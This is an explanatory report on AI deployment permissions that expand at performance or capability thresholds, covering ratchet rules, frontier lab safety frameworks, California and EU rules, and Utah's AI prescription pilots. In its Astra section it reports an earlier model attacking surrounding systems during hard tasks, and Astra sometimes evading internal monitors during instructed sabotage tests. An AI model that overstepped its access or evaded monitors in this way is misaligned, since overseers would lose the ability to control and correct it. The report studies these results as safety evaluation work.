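# Deployment permissions that expand when performance thresholds are met

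## What a performance-conditioned permission is, and when it counts as a ratchet

A performance-conditioned permission is a rule that gives an AI system, a company or a product more freedom once it has performed well enough on some measure. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) describes a design for AI agents that release software, in which an agent can at first only recommend actions. Once its recommendations reach 85 percent accuracy over 30 decisions, it may act, with a person approving each action.

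A rule of this kind has a measure (here, the accuracy of recommendations), a threshold, which is the value of the measure at which something changes (85 percent), and someone or something that applies the rule (here, expert reviewers together with automated tests). It also has a permission to be gained, and it may include a condition under which that permission shrinks again. A gate is the point at which a deployment may go further only if it meets the stated condition, and most designs have several in a row. The software agent needs 90 percent agreement with its human approvers over 50 actions before it may act alone within narrow limits. It then needs a 95 percent success rate over 100 deployments, with no policy violations, before it may act fully on its own under a kill switch and continuous audit. Passing each gate widens the scope of the permission, which is the users, uses, places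 and degree of autonomy that it covers.

### Loosening, tightening, and rules that do both

The software agent operates under a loosening rule, which grants more permission when performance is good enough. A tightening rule requires more protection when a system becomes more capable or performs worse. Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly start with tightening rules based on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer must have stated safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model or unauthorised action by it, such as refusals, monitoring and access checks.

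*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also discusses two other kinds of threshold. Limits on the computing power used in training are easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Limits on estimated risk bear most directly on harm, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two and the most common choice.

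Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the general form, which he calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. This rule tightens restrictions, but it is also a gate, because a developer that has put Y in place may then deploy a model with capability X. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise both restricts and permits deployment. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level of ability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs such safeguards during development.

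In the summer of 2026, evidence of dangerous ability led OpenAI to restrict its own work, and loosening those restrictions depended on a judgement about safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models and a continuing hold on its largest planned run of that kind. It attributed these to Astra and to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI's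 *Path to Astra* described stronger safeguards for the model's release.

A capability threshold depends on two assessments, one of the model's ability and one of the safeguards. A developer that wants to deploy benefits from a low result on the first and a generous one on the second. Under an ordinary loosening rule, the incentive is simpler because everyone who wants the permission wants a high score.

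### Who makes the move

Under automatic advance, permission expands when the threshold is reached, without anyone making a new decision. A small commercial example is OpenAI's usage tiers for its API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, an organisation moves up a tier when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500, and higher tiers generally have higher rate limits. The tiers are based on money spent rather than good conduct, and because the measure is a running total, it can never go down.

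Under discretionary advance, reaching the threshold only allows someone to decide whether to widen permission. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend anything from approval to further testing, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of company policies as of 2025, Anthropic required a written capability report and the signatures of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board when a model crossed a threshold.

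Neither arrangement is obviously safer. Nobody can lobby an automatic rule when the threshold is met, but the rule also leaves no one in a position to notice that the score no longer measures what it used to. A person with discretion can notice this, but may also have an incentive to expand the permission in order to ship a product.

### The rule written out

Let *L* be the level of permission, a whole number, and let *s* be the latest score, with higher scores better. Choose an upper threshold *u* and a lower threshold *d*, with *d* below *u*. After each round of measurement:

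- if *s* ≥ *u*, then *L* rises by one;
- if *s* < *d*, then *L* falls by one;
- otherwise *L* stays where it is.

The gap between *d* and *u* keeps permissions stable when a score fluctuates slightly. With a single cut-off, a system whose score hovered around it would gain and lose the same permission from round to round. For discretionary advance, the first line changes so that *L* rises only if *s* ≥ *u* and a named person approves.

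If *u* is 95 and *d* is 90, a system at level 1 that scores 96, 92, 85, 96 and 84 in successive rounds goes to level 2, stays at 2, drops to 1, returns to 2 and drops to 1. Without the second line of the rule, the same five scores take it to 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so it finishes two levels higher. This is a ratchet, a pattern in which permission rises on success but does not fall, or falls much less readily, on failure. The name comes from the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

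A rule with both thresholds still acts as a ratchet if measurement stops after the first 96. With no new score to fall below *d*, the system stays at level 2 permanently, even though the written rule allows permissions to be reduced. A running total, such as the API's credit purchases, has a similar effect because it cannot fall.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) explains why a system still needs to be measured when it has not changed, using a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can break those assumptions while the model, its strategy and its tools stay the same, and the old evidence then no longer supports the old permission. Shajari would restrict the agent to smaller positions, to trades that a human approves one by one, or to recommendations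 only. If an order was approved before the agent's limit shrank and is still in a queue, the system must check it again before sending it to market. Shajari tested the scheme only against a simulated broker, in one domain.

Shajari also treats authority as having many dimensions, including resources, spending limits, autonomy and the right to delegate. If a change narrows some of these and broadens others, the old and new permissions can't be ranked against each other. A single number *L* hides this, so it is a poor guide to whether permission has grown overall, though it is good enough for checking whether a rule allows permission to be reduced.

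Several recent designs for AI agents do allow demotion. The most complete is *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), which scores an agent by the share of its outputs that a human had to correct. An agent moves up a tier in a given skill only if its correction rate is below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three measurement windows earlier. It must also pass an automated quality check where one exists, and a human must authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate exceeds a set limit or the agent is too uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. The agent must then meet every promotion condition again, including a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, so they recommend planting test cases to check the reviewer. Their small pilot,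 with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, examined output quality and recovery from drift but did not test the promotion rule.

Other designs also include rules for withdrawing permissions. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an architecture for agents that repair computer networks, an agent is promoted only after it stays above the threshold on every metric for a minimum period. A burst of failures in one category of incident demotes the agent for that category, and a general spike in failures can return the whole system to only giving advice. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent automatically when, for example, an upgrade to its underlying model worsens one of its error measures. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states the general principle that access rights last only as long as the agent maintains the required measures of trust. These examples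 suggest that rules for withdrawing permissions are easy to write, but they don't show whether anyone will use the rules once a business depends on the permission.

A ratchet can also be deliberate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce agreed rules on what they may compute. It suggests that after a major incident, governments might agree that advanced AI is dangerous without knowing how dangerous. They could then start with very strict rules, which treat large workloads as dangerous unless known to be safe, and allow only changes that make the rules more permissive. This one-way restriction would be easier to build into the hardware than a requirement that future rules be fair to every state, but it would prevent governments from reversing a mistaken relaxation.

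### What would count as evidence of a ratchet

Growth in permission doesn't by itself show that a rule is a ratchet, because the rule is meant to give more permission to a system that improves. If the system in the example scores 96, 97 and 98, it climbs three levels whether or not the lower threshold exists. The two rules give different results only when a score falls. A record without demotions is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that nothing failed, that nobody checked, or that failure had no consequences. The cases worth studying are those in which a system did badly or a threshold was about to stop somebody. Four signs point to a ratchet.

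1. Failure does not reduce permission. The score drops below the lower threshold, or a serious incident occurs, and the level stays put.
2. Someone lowers or redefines the threshold when it would bind. Revision can be innocent, because early measures are often bad ones. What matters is the timing, and whether the new version lets through the very system that the old one was about to stop.
3. Permission spreads to uses or users that nobody tested. When a system or its data drifts in this way beyond the purposes for which someone approved it, the usual name is function creep.
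4. Going down takes more proof or more time than going up. An agent that can rise on 30 good decisions, and can fall only after a formal inquiry, is on a ratchet even though its rule has a lower threshold. Weber and Taneja built the opposite asymmetry.

A clear failure that the rule's operators knew about, but that did not reduce the system's permissions, is close to decisive evidence of a ratchet. A revised threshold or an untested use is weaker evidence because either can have a good explanation, so it takes a pattern of them to be convincing. A permission that shrank promptly after a failure is less likely to be a ratchet, especially if regaining it required new evidence.

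### What people expect of such rules

Supporters expect these permissions to let evidence govern access. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents if-then commitments as something people can accept even if they disagree about AI. Those who think dangerous abilities are imminent expect the commitments to bring safeguards soon, while those who think such abilities are remote expect them to require little beyond testing. The Frontier Model Forum adds that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc if thresholds aren't fixed in advance. Karnofsky acknowledges that testers will probably never be able to rule out that a model has a given dangerous ability, since better prompting or additional tools may bring out what they missed. He also doesn't expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, so he wants outside auditors and eventually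 regulation.

Sceptics expect permissions only to expand. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks the reader to imagine conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to be aligned with its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have since done those things or come close, and that development went on. Nobody made those commitments, so nobody broke them, but the argument does suggest that ideas about what would justify a pause can shift as models advance, which is an informal version of moving the threshold. OpenAI's pauses of August 2026 are evidence against the sceptics' view, though they were partial and some were short.

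A third group worries that the rules delay access to useful systems for too long. The Utah Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate behavioural healthcare, and cites this in defence of a pilot in which an AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions. OpenAI argues that models with strong cyber skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, which a long delay would prevent. Safeguards also require computing power, and OpenAI puts the overhead of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. A developer that waits may also fall behind one that does not. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests addressing this with an escape clause, which would let a company stop honouring its commitments if a rival not bound by them is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause would widen a company's permission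 without any new evidence that its own model was safe.

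## How AI companies' safety frameworks tie deployment to capability thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea behind these frameworks, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. By then, Google DeepMind had a framework too, and sixteen companies had announced that they would adopt something similar.

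The primer works through one if-then commitment in detail. It takes effect if a model reaches a tripwire capability, in this case the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse.

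Nobody can test for this tripwire directly, because that would mean giving novices a budget, basic equipment and the model, then counting how many released a weapon. Karnofsky writes that developers can instead set people laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn which steps are hardest. Most often, they give the model biology and chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that passes may or may not have the tripwire capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, with safeguards required once tests indicate that a model is near the tripwire. When developers conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, they are usually inferring it from substitute tasks, and they may deliberately reach that conclusion early.

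### High and Critical in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A capability is High if it significantly worsens an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent.

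In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- with suitable tools and no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them;
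- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

The definition attaches no number to "many" and no test to "hardened".

The requirements that follow a High finding depend on the area. For self-improvement, OpenAI must have strong security controls. For biology, it must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it must have both of these, plus safeguards against the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, which must be in place before large-scale use inside the company.

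If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not specify any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI judged Astra, the model whose cyber ability led it to pause some of its work in August 2026, under definitions from 2025 and safeguards it was still developing, because it had not finished rewriting its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of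 training by trial and reward. The company was then still working on a framework to codify this requirement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### From test results to release

The process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to find out what a skilled attacker could extract. Under the framework, the result counts as a lower bound on the model's ability. The scores go into a Capabilities Report.

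OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores for the biology tests linked to the High level. The scores in the last column include every refusal as a correct answer, so they are an upper estimate of how many questions the model could answer correctly.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
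| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge seldom written down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed two of the four thresholds on its unadjusted scores, and three when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI used the second count because a refusal can hide knowledge. The company also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might change the conclusion. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence and doesn't set the number of tests a model must pass to count as High.

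The Critical level in biology involved still more discretion. Astra fell short on all four tests of biological design. In one, which involved predicting how well variants of a viral shell would package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The other three tests were new, and OpenAI chose their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It describes setting these thresholds as "difficult" and calls the values preliminary.

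In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI concluded from several results taken together that Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of that material in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

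A model that reaches High or Critical needs a Safeguards Report. Staff list how the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm and match safeguards to each risk. They also decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. For Astra, OpenAI considered malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

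Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which also considers how much risk other developers' models already create. The group can recommend approval, further tests, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, so the group can't block a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but the procedure doesn't require the board's approval before a release.

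This leaves the judgement almost entirely with OpenAI's employees and board members. The framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. The status of the in-house specialists is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains.

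On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, with narrower access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

### What "sufficiently minimize" means

OpenAI's first framework came closer to a fixed rule. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI scored a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical after applying its safeguards. It could deploy a model that scored medium or below, and continue developing one that scored high or below. The 2025 version dropped this method, which involved rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model and which OpenAI called flawed. A model can score low because it refuses the test questions, and the score is then little evidence of what happens once somebody finds a way around the refusals.

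The replacement is better suited to the problem, but it gives no formula for turning its target levels for individual safeguards into an overall probability that thousands of people will die. In Astra's tests, for example, 8.5 percent of the requests got past the model's own refusals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people try, how much damage one success can do, and how much the classifiers and monitors around the model catch. The framework sets no acceptable value for any of these or for their combination.

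Some of the evidence on Astra was also unfavourable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which monitors partly rely on. When testers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. But it violated safety restrictions less often than Sol in the alignment tests overall. OpenAI published these findings and went ahead with deployment. Under the same framework, other reviewers could have seen the same results and decided to wait.

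OpenAI therefore has discretion over whether to expand deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that without a stated level of assurance the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair about the final decision, since OpenAI has not bound itself to any particular level of safety, but it understates the earlier steps. The Critical finding brought security requirements that stopped some of OpenAI's work on Astra, and the framework requires the company to publish its reasoning when it releases a major model.

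The framework also has a version of the escape clause that Karnofsky suggested. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

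### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in its 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most had the same main parts: capability thresholds, protection for model weights, safeguards on deployment, and conditions for stopping. The policies differ more in what they commit the companies to do than in the topics they cover.

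Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations if its competitors do not. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

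The policy lists four thresholds. A model reaches them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones;
- plausibly commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems;
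- automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields, above all AI itself.

Cyberattack, the area in which Astra was Critical, does not have a threshold of its own.

The research threshold is the closest to being quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a measure of effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

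A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the board's members. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models already create similar risks.

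Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end it even if Anthropic's own model had become no safer. In the second, all rivals at that capability level can make strong safety arguments of their own, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

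Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used Critical Capability Levels. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the framework left the company to choose safeguards for each level case by case. If a model reached an evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or add other protections. The third version, published in September 2025, calls for a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the developer has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

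| | What triggers the rule | What opens the gate | Who decides | What could close it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A finding of High or Critical capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Chief executive or a designated person; the board can reverse | Evidence of failing safeguards leads to a review |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds, plus regular Risk Reports | A judgement that benefits justify risks; stricter tests in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Trust | Later Risk Reports reassess the risks |
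| Google DeepMind, 2024 and 2025 | A Critical Capability Level, or an early-warning score | An adequate safety case | A governance body within the company | A hold on further deployment if safeguards are not ready |

The last column is the weakest in every row. OpenAI and Anthropic explain at length when a model may be released, but neither sets a condition under which a released model must be withdrawn. OpenAI does require a new assessment when a significant change, such as publishing a model's weights, makes its earlier reports no longer apply. This guards against a permission spreading to untested uses, but it does not reduce a permission after a failure. In terms of the simple two-threshold rule, these frameworks have an upper threshold but no lower one. The companies can still withdraw a model, but they would have to decide when to do so without a set rule.

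### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of public rules now apply to AI companies' safety frameworks. One is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, and checks that the safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company.

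The developer must then follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or an acceptable level of risk, so a company can loosen its legal obligations by loosening its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons for it.

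The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to making deployment conditional on acceptable risk. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires them to define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and state in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may proceed only if it is; otherwise they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. They must also report their assessment to the EU's AI Office. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks lack this requirement to scale back deployment, but under the code each developer still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

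In May 2026, OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its obligations under SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. The EU code also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. A model can therefore pose a risk that OpenAI has to assess under the law or the code and still fall below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which governs its release.

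## Rules that widen permission at a set number: prescriptions, medical software and driverless vehicles

The frontier AI companies' frameworks leave final release decisions to executives. In a few other fields, regulators have set a number at which a system may gain more freedom. Utah has done this for AI that renews prescriptions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for updates to medical software, and California for driverless vehicles. The three rules differ in who checks the number and whether anyone must then approve the added freedom.

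### Doctronic's three phases

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to pay the AI company Doctronic $4 to renew a prescription. About 190 medicines are eligible. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with electronic prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

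State law reserves such renewals for licensed clinicians, so Doctronic needed Utah to suspend enforcement for a limited period. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, is the text that the parties signed in October 2025. It sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
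- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

Published accounts disagree about the first two phases. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The signed agreement sets a single count of 250 patients, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10 percent of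 cases, but under the agreement physicians review every case in that phase and sampling starts only in the third.

The first count could rise substantially. The agreement's list sorts medicines into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and drugs for mental health. If the new groups follow those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance before all the groups have moved to the next stage. Counting each group separately also prevents the system from gaining more freedom with blood thinners through a long run of easy blood pressure renewals.

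All of these figures are counts of cases, which a system can reach however well or badly it performs. The agreement names measures of performance, including the share of requests that the AI approves and the rate at which physicians agree with it, but sets no required level for any of them. The office says that moving from the first phase to the second requires its approval. Without that requirement, the schedule would let Doctronic advance after its 250th patient whatever the reviews had found. Doctronic's advance therefore depends on a minimum number of cases and the office's discretion, and the public can't tell beforehand what result would be good enough.

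The state's formal powers are much better suited to ending the pilot than to moving it back a phase. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the ordinary law applies again. If Doctronic doesn't meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. The first term lasted 12 months, and any extension needs a new decision. But the agreement sets no rate of disagreement at which a system in the third phase would return to the first.

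### Later agreements with pass marks

Utah's second agreement has stricter written terms. It covers Legion Health's AI, which renews maintenance prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician reviews the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent. Physicians then review the next 1,000 retrospectively, and agreement must exceed 99 percent before the pilot moves to random monthly samples. These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

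The state added three more pilots in October 2026. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). An AI that starts a treatment has to make a diagnosis first, which Doctronic's system does not do when it renews an existing prescription. The office's rules for this kind of pilot are correspondingly tighter:

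- At first, two independent physicians must approve every AI-generated prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.
- The company may apply for retrospective review once physicians agree with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases, across hundreds of cases, and the system has not missed a single "hard stop". A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always block the prescription or send the patient to a human.
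- In the last stage, physicians check at least 10 percent of cases each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

These pilots also have the automatic demotion that Doctronic's agreement lacks. The company must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses autonomous operation, and physicians go back to reviewing everything. As written, the rules let a single serious event remove permission that took hundreds of good cases and an application to gain.

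The percentage thresholds alone are a poor guide to which pilot is safer. The acne pilot's threshold is 95 percent, lower than Legion's 98, even though the task is harder and a mistake could start someone on the wrong treatment. The zero-tolerance condition on hard stops partly compensates, because it covers the errors most likely to cause serious harm. The acne pilot also excludes oral drugs, children and severe cases.

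### How the choice of measure could open a gate

Doctronic's agreement rate in its early results depends on how agreement is defined. In May 2026, the state published figures for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended a renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with the recommendation 91 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the file. Either the first or the second physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

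The AI escalated the other 28 percent of cases to a physician. Reviewers judged 69 percent of those escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious. If recommendations and escalations count equally as decisions, the first reviewer agreed with the AI about 85 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). Doctronic's agreement has no pass mark, but the thresholds from Utah's other pilots suggest what effect each definition would have.

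| Definition of agreement | Doctronic's result | Meets 95%? | Exceeds 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts a recommended renewal | 91% | No | No |
| Either of two reviewers accepts it | 97% | Yes | No |
| First reviewer accepts any decision, including escalations | 85% | No | No |
| Either reviewer accepts a renewal; one reviewer accepts an escalation | 89% | No | No |

With a threshold of 95 percent, the same system on the same patients would pass under one definition and fail under the other three. The most favourable figure, 97 percent, was also the most widely repeated. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that calls the results "very reasonable", gives the 97 percent figure with its definition but omits the 91 percent figure. By November, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company was publicly describing its results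 as 97 percent agreement with human doctors.

There is a decent argument for the higher figure, because physicians disagree with one another and a reviewer who asks for one more blood test may just be more cautious than most colleagues. In about two thirds of the disputed renewals, the second physician sided with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If that is right, a competent doctor might also score around 91 percent with a single reviewer and so miss a 98 percent threshold.

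The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody is reported to have rechecked the renewals that the first physician accepted. Some of those may have been mistakes that a tired or hurried reviewer missed. Counting agreement from either physician can only raise the score, and adding a third reviewer could raise it again. Sending a random sample of the accepted renewals to a second physician would show whether the first reviewers were too strict or too lenient.

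The 91 percent agreement rate also calls for caution because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The company can also change the mix of cases behind the rate. Adam Oskowitz, its co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after learning which escalations were overly cautious. That would spare some patients unnecessary waits, but it would also add borderline cases, on which physicians are most likely to disagree, to the group used to calculate the rate. A company that wanted a higher rate could instead escalate every difficult case.

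The state says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer requests. Yet one of the benchmarks in Doctronic's first phase is the share of requests that the AI approves. Because that benchmark has no pass mark, it's hard to know whether the office would count a higher share as an improvement.

### The call for suspension, and where the pilot stands

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately and wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the recommendation. The board objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, which a physician uses to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. A patient who skips this review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

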